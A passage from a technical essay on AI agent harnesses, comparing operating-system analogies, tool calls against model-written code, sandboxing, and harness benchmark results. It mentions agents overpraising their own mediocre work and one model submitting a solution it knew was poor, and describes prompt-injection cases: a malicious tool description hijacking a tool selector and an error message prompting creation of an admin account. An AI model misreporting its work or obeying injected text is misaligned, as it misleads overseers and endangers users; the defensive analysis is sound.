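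Harnesses are still large. When Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code's source in March 2026, the code ran to about 512,000 lines, according to TechTalks' *Why harness engineering is becoming the new AI moat* (2026). That number doesn't show how much of the code compensates for weaknesses in the model. In *Operating System*, nanxingw argues that some of a harness's work will remain however good models become. Computers still use virtual memory although they have far more memory than they once did. Similarly, a harness with several agents must still decide which one runs next and how many tokens each task is worth, because every token costs money.

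The charge is hardest to defend on the requirement that the harness's version guarantee less than the host's, because a model has abilities but guarantees nothing in the sense of the four-part test. A harness that runs a program's tests before accepting the work as finished does so every time, while a model told to run them may skip them. Models can also be poor judges of their own work. Anthropic found that agents tended to praise what they had produced even when a human could see it was mediocre.

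An old planner can therefore be slow, costly and worse than the model at planning without showing the inner-platform effect in the strict sense. When a model improves enough to lose a weakness, the code that compensated for it becomes unnecessary, but code that enforces a rule stays useful as long as the rule still matters.

### The model's place in the operating-system analogy

People who compare agents to operating systems disagree about which part the model corresponds to. The answer matters for security, because an operating system relies on some of its parts to check the others.

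In September 2023, Karpathy (2023) described the language model as "the kernel process of a new Operating System". The model would coordinate text, sound and images, run programs, browse the internet and retrieve files. This idea became known as the "LLM OS". That December, *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (2023) set out a fuller version called AIOS, with the model as the kernel and agents as its applications. Pirch and colleagues instead compare the model to an untrusted user and the harness to the kernel. Li and colleagues treat the model and its context together as the processor, and the harness as the operating system.

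| Mapping | Model | Context | Tools | What controls access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* | kernel | memory | devices and libraries | the model |
| Pirch and colleagues | untrusted user | memory | system calls | the harness, as kernel |
| Li and colleagues | processor | part of the processor | system calls | the harness, as operating system |

If the model is the kernel, security checks belong in the model, where they are advisory rules that anyone who can put text into the context can try to override. Karpathy wrote, in a post reproduced by WaytoAGI, that concepts from computer security carry over to the new system, including attacks and defences. But an agent's model reads untrusted input, and the kernel is the part of an operating system that most needs protection from such input.

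Proponents of the kernel comparison have since changed it. *AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) turned the AIOS idea into working software but treated the model like a processor core. A separate program, the AIOS kernel, checks an agent's access rights before carrying out an operation. Karpathy made a similar change in his 2025 talk *Software is Changing (Again)*, comparing the model to a processor and the context to its memory. In a March 2026 post that nanxingw quotes, he called the model the processor, the agent the kernel and the harness the full operating system.

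If the model is an untrusted user, the checks belong in the harness or below it. Pirch and colleagues point out that an operating system should stay secure even when users fall for phishing or install malicious software. They identify three boundaries where checks can go. At the network boundary, a gateway determines who may send messages to the agent. At the kernel boundary, the harness controls which tools and session logs the model can reach. The file-system boundary separates the harness from the rest of the machine, so a check there can limit the damage if the harness has a fault.

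The processor comparison puts the checks in the same places, but for a different reason. An ordinary kernel relies on the processor to carry out instructions exactly and to keep programs out of ring 0. nanxingw notes that a well-written paragraph might persuade a model to ignore these limits, which can't happen with a chip. An operating system on such a processor would seem impossible to secure, because its own checks would run on it too. A harness's checks avoid this problem because they run on the computer's real processor, except when the harness asks a model to judge whether an action is safe. Li and colleagues warn that such a check reads text the agent controls, so an attacker may be able to influence it.

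An operating system keeps programs apart even though they share a processor. Inside an agent, the user's request, a web page and a sub-agent's report share a model, and any of them can lead to an action with the user's full authority. A sandbox around the whole agent limits that authority but doesn't separate these inputs from one another. For more separation, Pirch and colleagues suggest running each add-on in a fresh context with narrowly defined powers.

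In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) call the disagreement a "metaphor conflict". They propose dividing the system into two parts: one runs the model and produces uncertain results, and the other is predictable and controls what the first may do. This division closely matches the difference between advisory and enforced rules, and it specifies where the checks go without settling whether the model is a processor or a kernel.

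### Operating systems for agents and agents as operating systems

Li and colleagues distinguish two uses of the operating-system analogy. Some researchers build an operating system for agents, adding a layer beneath them to manage the resources they share. Li and colleagues instead treat the agent itself as an operating system and examine which protections it lacks.

AIOS is an operating system for agents. Mei and colleagues designed it partly because existing frameworks let every agent send requests straight to the model. On a shared graphics processor, a request could fail for lack of memory, and the agent would retry until it succeeded. In AIOS, agents make requests through system calls, such as `llm_generate` to run the model and `tool_run` to use a tool. The kernel queues these requests and can process them in order of arrival or give each agent a turn. To switch between agents, it can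 interrupt the model partway through an answer, save the unfinished text and resume later. In Mei and colleagues' tests, agents ran up to 2.1 times as fast with AIOS.

Linux has no direct equivalent of this queue, because it allocates processor time without tracking which work belongs to which prompt. The memory manager in AIOS looks more like an inner platform. It gives each agent a fixed amount of the computer's memory and, by default, starts moving less-used items to disk when that memory is 80% full. Operating systems have long done something similar with virtual memory, and AIOS runs on an ordinary operating system. But AIOS sizes each agent's share to fit within the model's maximum context length, which Linux doesn't take into account.

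Steinder and Franke want a standard operating system for agents that gives any harness thirteen basic functions without replacing existing systems. They write, "The platform must enforce what the agent's prompts can only request." Their model is Kubernetes, which runs applications across many machines and isolates them with Linux's own namespaces. Chromium's sandbox also relies on the operating system's own protections.

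Li and colleagues say an agent is already an operating system for security purposes if it meets three criteria. It must share the machine's resources among several activities, such as a main task and its sub-agents. It must control the interface through which those activities reach files, networks and other resources. It must also keep information that affects later sessions. A chatbot without tools meets none of these. A program that calls a weather service and remembers nothing afterwards meets only the second, and a modern coding agent meets all three.

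Developers of an operating system for agents can treat the inner-platform charge as a warning, because they can still change the design. They can check each proposed function against Linux or Kubernetes before building it. When an agent already acts as an operating system, the charge applies to code that people use now. Developers could add the missing protections to the harness or return the work to the host, as Quine does by running each agent as an ordinary operating-system process.

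## Tool calls as a small programming language

An agent's harness executes tool calls much as an interpreter executes a program's statements, one at a time. The calls therefore form a small programming language, in which each call is a statement and the results in the context serve as variables. The model writes the program as it runs, producing each statement after seeing the result of the last one, so every branch and every pass through a loop requires an inference, which is a full run of the model.

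This makes tool calls a candidate for the inner-platform effect, with the harness's own programming language, usually Python or JavaScript, as the host platform.

### The format of a tool call

Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, a September 2025 post from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, explain how a model makes a tool call. Developers train the model to output a special token, with no equivalent in ordinary text, that marks the start of a call, and another that marks the end. Between them the model writes a message in JSON, a common text format for structured data. A call for the weather in Austin looks like this:

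```json
{
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "arguments": { "location": "Austin, TX, USA" }
}
```

When the model writes the end marker, the harness pauses it, runs the tool, and puts the result into the context between two more special tokens. Users cannot type these tokens, so the model can distinguish a tool's result from a user's message. The result may still be untrustworthy, since a web page that a tool fetches may contain a prompt injection.

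### What the language lacks

The first missing feature is the named variable. Without it, the model has to copy one tool's result into the next call, as with the weather forecast and the spreadsheet. In an example from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025), a user wants a meeting transcript from Google Drive attached to a customer record in Salesforce. The transcript enters the context as the first tool's result, and the model then copies all of it into the arguments of the second call. For a two-hour meeting, this could mean processing another 50,000 tokens. Anthropic adds that models may make more copying mistakes when documents are long.

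Loops and conditions are also missing. Suppose an agent must wait until the message "deployment complete" appears in a chat channel. A program can check the channel every five seconds with a loop of a few lines. With tool calls, the model has to request each check, read the result and request each pause. The extra inferences are useful when the condition needs judgement, such as whether a customer's message sounds angry, which a model can decide but which is hard to write as an `if` statement.

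Composition means feeding the result of one function straight into another. In *Your MCP Doesn’t Need 30 Tools*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) complains that agents lose the ability to "compose without inference" when they move from the command line to MCP. Ronacher's example is pexpect, a Python library for controlling interactive programs, whose main class has 36 functions. If each function were a separate tool, copying a file to a server that asks for a password would take three calls: to start the copy, wait for the prompt and send the password.

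Ronacher instead built an MCP server with a single tool that runs Python code and keeps its variables between calls. An agent used it to find the bug in a crashing program in about seven calls and 45 seconds. Ronacher then asked the agent to save what it had done as a script, which repeated the whole session in one call and under five seconds. The agent had already solved the problem before the second run, so the comparison mainly shows the value of keeping and reusing code.

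Finally, tool calls have only half of a type system. An MCP server declares the types of a tool's arguments, so software can reject a call that has text where a number should be. Declaring the format of the result is optional, so a customer record can arrive without a balance and raise no error. The incomplete record then goes into the context, and the model may not detect the omission.

### Checking 50 customers

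Suppose a company asks an agent which of its 50 customers have a bill more than 30 days overdue. The agent's `get_account` tool returns one customer's account. The instructions, tool descriptions and list of customers take up 5,000 tokens, and each call and its result add another 350.

If the agent checks one customer at a time, the model reads 5,000 tokens before the first call, 5,350 before the second and so on. After the fiftieth result it reads 22,500 tokens and writes its answer. That makes 51 inferences, and the total number of tokens read is:

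51 × 5,000 + 350 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 50) = 255,000 + 446,250 = 701,250

In general, if the fixed context is *F* tokens and each call adds *a* tokens, the model reads (*n* + 1)*F* + *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens for *n* calls. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. With 100 customers, the total would be 2,272,500 tokens, more than three times as many.

Alternatively, the model can write a program:

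```python
for customer in customers:
    account = get_account(customer)
    if account["days_overdue"] > 30:
        print(customer)
```

The model reads 5,000 tokens and writes this code. The harness runs it and adds the code and its output to the context, but not the 50 account records. If the code and output take up 700 tokens, the model reads 5,700 tokens in the second inference and gives the answer. The total is 10,700 tokens, about a sixty-fifth of what the step-by-step version needs.

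Caching narrows the cost gap. Only 22,500 of the 701,250 tokens are new; the rest are repeats, because each request begins with the same text as the one before. A provider can store its work on that text and reuse it, usually at a lower price. If a cached token cost a tenth as much as a new one, the step-by-step version would cost as much as about 90,000 new tokens and the program as much as 6,200, making the program about 15 times cheaper instead of 65. The user would still have to wait for all 51 inferences, because caching doesn't remove any of them.

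Parallel calls help more. Many models can output several tool calls at once, and a model that requests all 50 accounts together needs only two inferences. It reads 5,000 + 22,500 = 27,500 tokens, less than three times as many as with the program. This works because no customer's check depends on another's. If the agent had to look up each customer's parent company and then check that company's account, it could not make all the calls at once, because the second group would need the results of the first. The model must still find the overdue accounts by reading 50 records, while the program compares the numbers exactly.

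Measurements on real agents show the same growth, though less extreme. *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (2026) tested a single agent with MCP tools. The agent used an average of 4,671 tokens on simple queries and 34,959 on complex ones, mainly because every tool response stayed in its context.

### Errors over many steps

More inferences also create more opportunities for mistakes. If a task has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, the chance that it gets them all right is *p*ⁿ. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 50 steps without an error in about 61% of attempts, and 100 steps in about 37%.

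The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that some models made more new mistakes when the context contained more of their earlier ones. Larger models did this too, but Qwen3 models with "thinking" turned on, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not. For models that do this, the formula underestimates the chance of further mistakes once the first has occurred.

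Running a task several times and taking the most common answer can remove random errors. *LEAD* (2026) points out that this fails if the model consistently gets one step wrong, because most attempts will then contain the same mistake.

For many agents, *p*ⁿ also underestimates the chance of finishing the task, because it treats every mistake as permanent. A failed tool call usually returns an error message, and the model can try again. If the agent in the example noticed and fixed half of its mistakes, its success rate over 100 steps would rise from 37% to about 61%.

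The customer program replaces 50 separate judgements by the model with one piece of code, which Python applies to all 50 customers. But if the model writes `> 3` instead of `> 30`, the program applies the wrong rule to every customer. Such mistakes affect more results, but they are easier to find and fix because a person can read the code, correct it and run it again.

### A customer tool that grows into a query language

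Developers can reduce the number of calls by making each tool more powerful, but this can give the model more data than it needs. In *MCPs are Boring*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Odendahl (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for OpenAI's contact details. The only tool for the customer database returns all 36 companies, so the model has to read the whole list to find one email address.

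The developer therefore adds a tool that returns one company by name. This tool fails when the model misspells the name. The developer then adds a flag, `contact=true`, for users who want only the contact details. By the time the developer has covered every case, Odendahl says, the tool has become "something crazy like GraphQL", a query language in which a program specifies which data to return. The model now has to write queries for this tool and will sometimes get them wrong.

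The designers of the 2006 loan program made the same mistake. Odendahl concedes that with the original tool, once all 36 companies are in the context, the user can ask something the developer never planned for, such as which ones are in San Francisco. Odendahl says such a broad query might use 20,000 tokens, cost 50 cents and take five minutes, though these figures are illustrative rather than measured.

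Odendahl's solution is to let the model use SQL. To find how many orders John Smith placed last month, the model lists the database's tables, looks at the structure of two of them, and writes a query that joins them and returns only the count. A special-purpose tool might require first and last names separately, reject the date format, and then return every item on every invoice for the model to add up. With SQL, the database also applies its own types and access rules, which a custom tool would have to copy. Once the query works, the model can save it in the database as a view and reuse it.

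Odendahl goes further and says an agent needs only one tool, `eval`, a function in many languages that runs whatever code it receives.

### Letting the model write the program

Researchers had already tried this in 2024 with CodeAct, in which a model acts by writing Python code instead of JSON calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its results as up to 20% higher success on tasks with several tools, in 30% fewer turns. Models have since improved so much at both coding and tool calling that these figures are now mostly of historical interest.

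Varda and Pai's Code Mode applies the idea to MCP. The harness collects the tool descriptions from each MCP server and converts them into functions in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type declarations. The model sees these functions but has only one tool, which runs code. Only what the code prints goes back into the context.

Varda and Pai argue that models are better at writing code than at making tool calls because they have learned from millions of real software projects but only from artificial examples of tool calls. They compare asking a model to call tools to asking Shakespeare to write a play in Mandarin after a month of lessons. Their post includes no benchmark to support this explanation. Its TypeScript also restores only limited type checking. In the example they print, the declared result of every function can have any fields with any values, so the compiler can't catch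 a program that reads the wrong field.

Anthropic's version stores each tool as a file in a folder for its server. The agent looks through the folders and reads only the definitions it needs. Anthropic says this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000 in its example, but gives no details of a test. The code can also filter data before the model reads it, for example by fetching a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows, selecting the pending orders and printing the first five.

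Some data can bypass the model. A program can copy customers' email addresses from a spreadsheet into Salesforce without printing them. If the program does print some, the harness can replace them with numbered placeholders and restore the real addresses when a later tool call needs them. With ordinary tool calls and no such replacement, every address would pass through the model's context.

In 2026 Cloudflare released an MCP server that covers its entire programming interface, which has over 2,500 operations. Carey's *Code Mode*, the post that announced the server, says that describing each operation as a separate tool would take 1.17 million tokens, more than the most advanced models could hold in their context. The server instead has two tools, `search` and `execute`, whose descriptions take about 1,000 tokens. The model passes JavaScript to `search` to filter the list of operations, and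 to `execute` to call them.

Carey's example is a request to protect a website from attackers who flood it with traffic. The agent searched for the relevant operations, looked up the format of one, listed the site's existing rules and fetched their settings in four tool calls. The reduction from 1.17 million tokens to 1,000 applies only to the tool descriptions. The agent still uses tokens for the code it writes and the results it reads.

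### How Cloudflare confines generated code

A harness that runs code from a model has to limit what that code can do. Cloudflare runs the code in isolates, which are separate instances of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds and needs a few megabytes of memory, so Cloudflare can create one for each program and delete it afterwards. The program has no network access by default. Cloudflare's developer documentation, *Codemode*, also gives a default time limit of 30 seconds.

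The program still has to reach the agent's MCP servers. Normally, a program connects to a service over the network and sends an API key, a secret that works like a password. In Code Mode, the harness instead gives the program a JavaScript object, which Cloudflare calls a binding, for each server. When the program calls a function on the binding, the request goes to the harness outside the isolate. The harness adds the key and forwards the request to the server, so the program can use the server without having the key or a general network connection.

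If a prompt injection causes the model to write code that sends the user's keys to an attacker, enforced rules prevent the code from reading the keys or connecting to the attacker's machine.

Bindings limit which services a program can use, but they don't stop it from misusing those services. If one binding can read private documents and another can send email, a program can email the documents to an attacker. The harness or the servers have to prevent that. Carey's server, for example, limits the agent to the permissions that the user selected when connecting it.

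Operating systems offer containers for the same job, but Varda and Pai chose isolates because they are faster and cheaper. Isolates rely on V8 to contain the program, so a serious bug in V8 could let the program out. Chromium deals with this risk by adding an operating-system sandbox around the process that runs a website's code.

### Independent comparisons

In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested both approaches on a simulated company with 12 MCP servers and 42 tools. The 119 test tasks included looking up chains of records, adding up invoices and acting only if a condition held. A program judged success by checking the company's data afterwards, not by what the model wrote. Rai set the hypotheses and analysis before running the final tests on three models with downloadable weights.

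For code mode, Rai wrote short descriptions of what each tool returns, such as whether the result is a list and which fields it has. The last column shows the results without those descriptions.

| Model | Tokens per task, tool calls | Tokens per task, code | Success, tool calls | Success, code | Success, code without result descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26,602 | 4,362 | 86% | 99% | 98% |
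| Gemma-4-26B | 16,779 | 5,112 | 87% | 89% | 66% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 74,608 | 7,553 | 36% | 56% | 16% |

Code used 70–90% fewer tokens with all three models. Success rates also improved, and the improvement was statistically clear for Qwen and Nemotron, but Gemma's could be due to chance. Without the result descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with ordinary tool calls. The missing type declarations matter more when the model writes code, because a program has to specify in advance which field to read. With ordinary tool calls, the model can read each result and adapt to it.

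The advantage of code grew with the number of tools. In a small test with ten tasks and 200 tools, Qwen used about 148,000 tokens per task with tool calls and 7,800 with code. With 2,000 tools, the tool descriptions alone no longer fit in the context, so the tool-calling agent failed every task, while the agent that wrote code completed nine of the ten.

Rai had expected that first using a small model to select the relevant tools would bring a further improvement, but the results didn't confirm this. The selector also introduced a weakness. When Rai added a malicious tool with an instruction in its description to select it for every task, a general-purpose language model acting as the selector chose it 39 times out of 39.

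All of this took place in a simulation, where the tools responded instantly, while real services respond more slowly. The tasks came from only 21 templates, and the token totals count cached tokens the same as new ones.

Patel and colleagues ran a narrower test on more models, giving 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI 309 tasks from BFCL, an established benchmark for tool calling. Eleven of the models did at least as well with code as with JSON. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 72.2% with JSON and 82.8% with code. On average, however, code scored slightly lower than JSON, at 77.0% against 78.6%, because three older OpenAI models wrote the characters `\n` where the program needed line breaks, so most of their longer programs failed to run. GPT-4o dropped from 81.9% with JSON to 55.0% with code.

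The tools in this benchmark only return the arguments they receive, so it tests whether a model chooses the right functions and arguments, but not whether it can use real results. When one function's output should have become the next one's input, the models had to calculate the intermediate value themselves.

The same researchers measured what happens when a model must make many independent calls at once. Below about 26 calls, code used more tokens than JSON because the instructions for writing it are long. At 48 calls, JSON used 5,097 tokens and code used 3,535. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every call in tests of up to 70 calls, but it left some out in a quarter of the tests at 72 and in every test at 100. With code, it made all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 with either method, so the limit comes from particular models and not from JSON itself. For the 50 customers, parallel calls would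 probably have been reliable with both models.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared writing code with calling tools one at a time, using ten real MCP servers and three older GPT models. Writing code took fewer tokens, less time and fewer turns, with results of similar quality on most tasks. On some tasks that used three servers, code did worse because the model left out a condition when it wrote the program. An agent that makes one call at a time can notice such a problem partway through and change course. Step-by-step calls also sometimes did better in open-ended work, such as summarizing material from Wikipedia, where each result affects what the agent should look for next.

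Coding agents provide a different test, because they already have a shell and can run programs. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) let Claude Code and Codex act only through code. Patel and colleagues report that the share of tasks solved changed by less than three percentage points. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, the change in cost was statistically clear for Codex but not for Claude Code.

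### Computing power and reliability

Tool calls have no loops, but the model can make up for this by repeating the same call. The question of whether this makes an agent as powerful as an ordinary computer has a mathematical answer.

The standard of comparison is the Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can simulate every other one, so it can run any program. A language model alone can't run every program because its context has a maximum length. If its output is deterministic, it is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states.

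*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that external memory removes this limit. In its construction, a short program fetches a prompt from memory and gives it to the model. The model outputs assignments such as `i+=1`, which the program carries out in memory before fetching the next prompt. Schuurmans wrote prompts that made the model follow the rules of a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. There were only 29 situations to check, and Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B got all of them right with randomness turned off, so it can simulate the machine for any number of steps.

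This result still relied on a program outside the model to parse its output. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removed the need for that program. The model adds each new output to the end of a long text while its context window moves forward through that text, so the text serves as the tape. This version uses 2,027 rules, and Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every one correctly.

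A tool-calling agent with unlimited storage can therefore, in principle, compute anything that a Python program can. But both proofs depend on checking every possible input in advance, which was feasible for 29 situations and for 2,027 but is impossible for an agent that reads customers' emails. Schuurmans described the 2023 model's behaviour as "brittle" even in the controlled setting. The prompts use only "if-then" because the model could not reliably handle "if-then-else". Newer models are far better at this but still not perfectly reliable, whereas Python carries out every `if` statement exactly as written.

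Like the three-column database table, the inner interpreter is thus weaker in what it guarantees and not in what it can express.

### Inspecting and approving single calls

The best argument for tool calls is that people and software can check them one at a time. Before an agent sends an email, the harness can show the user the recipient, subject and text. A program that sends emails is harder to approve, because the recipients may depend on data it hasn't fetched yet and some of its code may run only in unusual cases. The user has to approve everything the program might do in advance. Single calls are also easy to match against rules, such as "allow `get_account` but ask before `send_email`", and they leave a readable log.

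Generated code can keep part of this benefit. In Code Mode, every tool call in the program goes through the harness with its actual arguments, so the harness can still check it against a rule and log it. The harness could also pause the program to ask the user for approval, but Cloudflare's doesn't do this yet. According to Cloudflare's documentation, Code Mode leaves out any tool that needs approval, and developers should offer those tools as ordinary tool calls. An agent could then use a program to find the overdue customers and a separate call to send each reminder email. CaMeL, a research system, runs generated code in a restricted interpreter that checks each tool call against a policy.

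A user who has to approve every call may stop reading the requests after 50 in a row, and a four-line loop is easier to review than 50 separate calls. Odendahl suggests making approval more useful by letting users edit a call before it runs. If the model misspells a company's name, the user can correct it without running the model again.

Separate calls also make it easier to recover from a failure. Suppose a program emails reminders to 50 customers and crashes after the 29th. Running it again would send 29 people a second email, unless the program kept a record of its progress. If the agent makes a separate call for each email, its context already shows who has received one.

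Code may also create new openings for prompt injection. Felendler and colleagues built a malicious database tool that returned an error message containing an instruction to create an administrator account. The agent responded by rewriting its program, and the new program created the account. They classify this attack as specific to agents that write code. That seems too strong, because an ordinary tool-calling agent also receives error messages as text and could follow the same instruction. In a small trial by Rai, injected instructions succeeded in 15% of runs with tool calls and 9% with code, a difference that could be due to chance.

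Whether tool calls show the inner-platform effect depends on the task. They do when an agent checks 50 accounts, because the host language already has loops and variables, tool calls copy them with weaker guarantees, and approving each harmless lookup gains nothing. For a payment or an email, being able to stop a specific action can matter more than the lost guarantees, in which case the fourth condition fails. That benefit shrinks if the agent also has an unrestricted shell, or a tool like Ronacher's that can start any program on the machine.

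## Planning, scheduling and sub-agents outside the model

In the basic agent loop, the model chooses each step after reading the latest tool result. Sypherd and Belle (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems*, call this implicit planning, because the model never writes out a complete plan. Many harnesses instead use explicit plans, where a developer or a separate call to the model sets out the steps before the agent carries them out.

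### Chains, graphs, planners and orchestrators

Suppose a company wants to send a reminder to each customer with an overdue bill. The simplest design is a fixed chain, in which the developer's code looks up the accounts, has the model draft the reminders and then sends them. The model writes the text but can't add, skip, repeat or reorder steps. Early versions of LangChain built agents from chains like this.

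Chains handle loops badly, such as going back to rewrite a draft that has the wrong amount. Wang, Xu and colleagues say this weakness led to LangGraph (*An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, 2025). In LangGraph, the developer defines a graph in which each node is a step and each arrow is a permitted move between steps. The model's output can determine which arrow the program follows, but it can't create a new one. The developer can also add a breakpoint, where the program waits for a person's approval.

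A planner-executor design makes two kinds of call to the model. The planner call only writes a list of steps. The executor calls use the tools, starting from a new prompt that contains the list.

An orchestrator splits a task among sub-agents and combines their results. One sub-agent might check the accounts while another drafts the reminders. The framework CrewAI gives each agent a role and tasks within a "crew", and MetaGPT imitates the procedures of a software company. The orchestrator can be ordinary code or a model. In Claude Code it is the main agent, which can start a sub-agent to search a codebase or plan its next steps.

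These designs have different hosts. A chain repeats what any programming language does when it runs one statement after another, so the developer could write the reminder program as a few lines of Python. A graph resembles a workflow engine such as Apache Airflow, which runs the steps of a job in the right order, records which have finished and retries those that fail. But LangGraph also allows loops, which Airflow doesn't, and agents often need them to return to an earlier step. A planner duplicates the model's own reasoning. An orchestrator divides the work, which the model could do itself, and starts, pauses and stops several workers, which an operating system already does.

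### The same model in simple and elaborate harnesses

Explicit planners spread when models planned badly. In December 2024, Sypherd and Belle cited several studies that had found models to be poor planners, and advised developers to write the plan by hand for repetitive tasks. Researchers test whether such layers still help by running the same model in different harnesses.

In 2025, the team behind SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software bugs, released a version of about 100 lines called mini-SWE-agent. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fixed 65% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked by human annotators. Anthropic had reported 70% with its own harness. SWE-bench describes the small harness as a shell and a simple ReAct loop, in which the model reasons in text, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Newer models score higher in the same harness. Vals AI, which tests models,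 lists 79.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 82.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Those scores show how much the models improved, but not what a larger harness would have added.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) made that comparison on long tasks. METR is a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks that agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in a ReAct loop as in Claude Code. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code scored higher 50.7% of the time.

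METR compared GPT-5's performance in Codex with its performance in Triframe, METR's own, more elaborate harness. Before each action in Triframe, one sub-agent gives advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then runs only the top-rated action. Codex did better in 14.5% of the samples, so Triframe may have been better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct.

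Claude Code and Codex also tell the model to keep a to-do list during long tasks, which leaves the plan under the model's control. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of security tasks, credits Claude Code's list with keeping the agent from rereading the same files. METR saw a drawback in one run, where Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan and recognized only at the fourth step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach.

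Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has more evidence in favour of the larger harnesses. Its developers wrote a deliberately simple harness, Terminus, so that they could compare models on equal terms. By July 2026 the leaderboard for version 2.1 had six models that had run both in Terminus 2 and in the harness of the company that made the model:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Company's own harness |
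|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% (Claude Code) |

Five of the six models scored higher in the company's harness, but each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro scored eight points higher in the simple harness.

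The gap was much wider for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, which scored 77.3% in Codex and 54.8% in Terminus 2, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. For GPT-5.5 the gap was about five points. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% in Codex, according to Snorkel AI, and 87.27% in Terminus 2, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). Different organisations ran the two GPT-6 Astra tests, but the trend matches Cleary's finding that the gap between Claude Code and Cursor shrank with newer models.

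Faults in a benchmark can also reverse a result. On version 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in Terminus 2 and 58% in Claude Code. The benchmark's developers then fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had allowed too little time or memory for a correct solution to finish. On the corrected version, Opus 4.6 scored 63.8% in Terminus 2 and 70.1% in Claude Code.

Results on everyday tasks are mixed, even with recent models. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in five harnesses on 100 tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. For a typical model, the best harness scored 8.3 points above the worst, while changing the model made a difference of 47.9 points. Among the five best models, which had similar scores, the harness made slightly more difference than the model (9.6 points against 7.9).

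No company's harness had a consistent advantage in that test. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 65.3% in Pi, a small open-source harness, compared with 64.7% in Codex. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.3% in Hermes, another open-source harness, and 63.0% in Claude Code. Pi also had the highest average across models, although only 2.5 points separated the five harnesses. Koc and several co-authors maintain OpenClaw, which came third.

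Other tests found larger differences. In *EverydayBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna completed 25 of 77 tasks in Codex and 10 in Qwen Code. In *OS-Bench* (2026), where agents adapt programs to a different operating system, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 21 tasks in the harness OpenHands and 10 in SWE-agent, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best in SWE-agent.

A harness can still make a large difference, but these comparisons don't show that an outside planner causes it, because they change the tools, instructions and loop together. METR describes Codex as a simple loop with a better file-editing tool and much longer instructions than METR's own harnesses have, so GPT-5.4's 22-point advantage in Codex is not evidence for a separate planner.

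### A test of planning

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, came closer to isolating the effect of planning. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three harnesses: a ReAct loop, a planner followed by an executor, and a three-part design in which a planner divides the task, an actor does the work and a rater reviews it.

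On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points across harnesses and was lowest in ReAct. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software bug, and the difference falls to 14 points if they count as failures. Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on these questions from the designs with a planner, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points across harnesses. On the easier questions, Opus did best in ReAct.

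This is good evidence that a planner can help, but Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off because the cost of reasoning was hard to predict. That mode lets a model plan before it acts, as a planner does. The ReAct agent also had a web browser, while the other two designs had a search tool. The results suggest that a planner can substitute for missing reasoning, but they don't show whether it adds anything to a model that already reasons before each step.

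In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times. AgentRace's *Insights*, which compares agent frameworks, describes one way that orchestrators increase token use. In CrewAI, a central agent questions its sub-agents one after another and keeps all the earlier messages in its prompt, so the prompt grows with every sub-agent. AgentRace also found that running the model took more than 85% of the total time in most frameworks, even on GAIA, which uses many tools, so a more efficient scheduler for the rest of the work would save little time.

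### Problems that developers report

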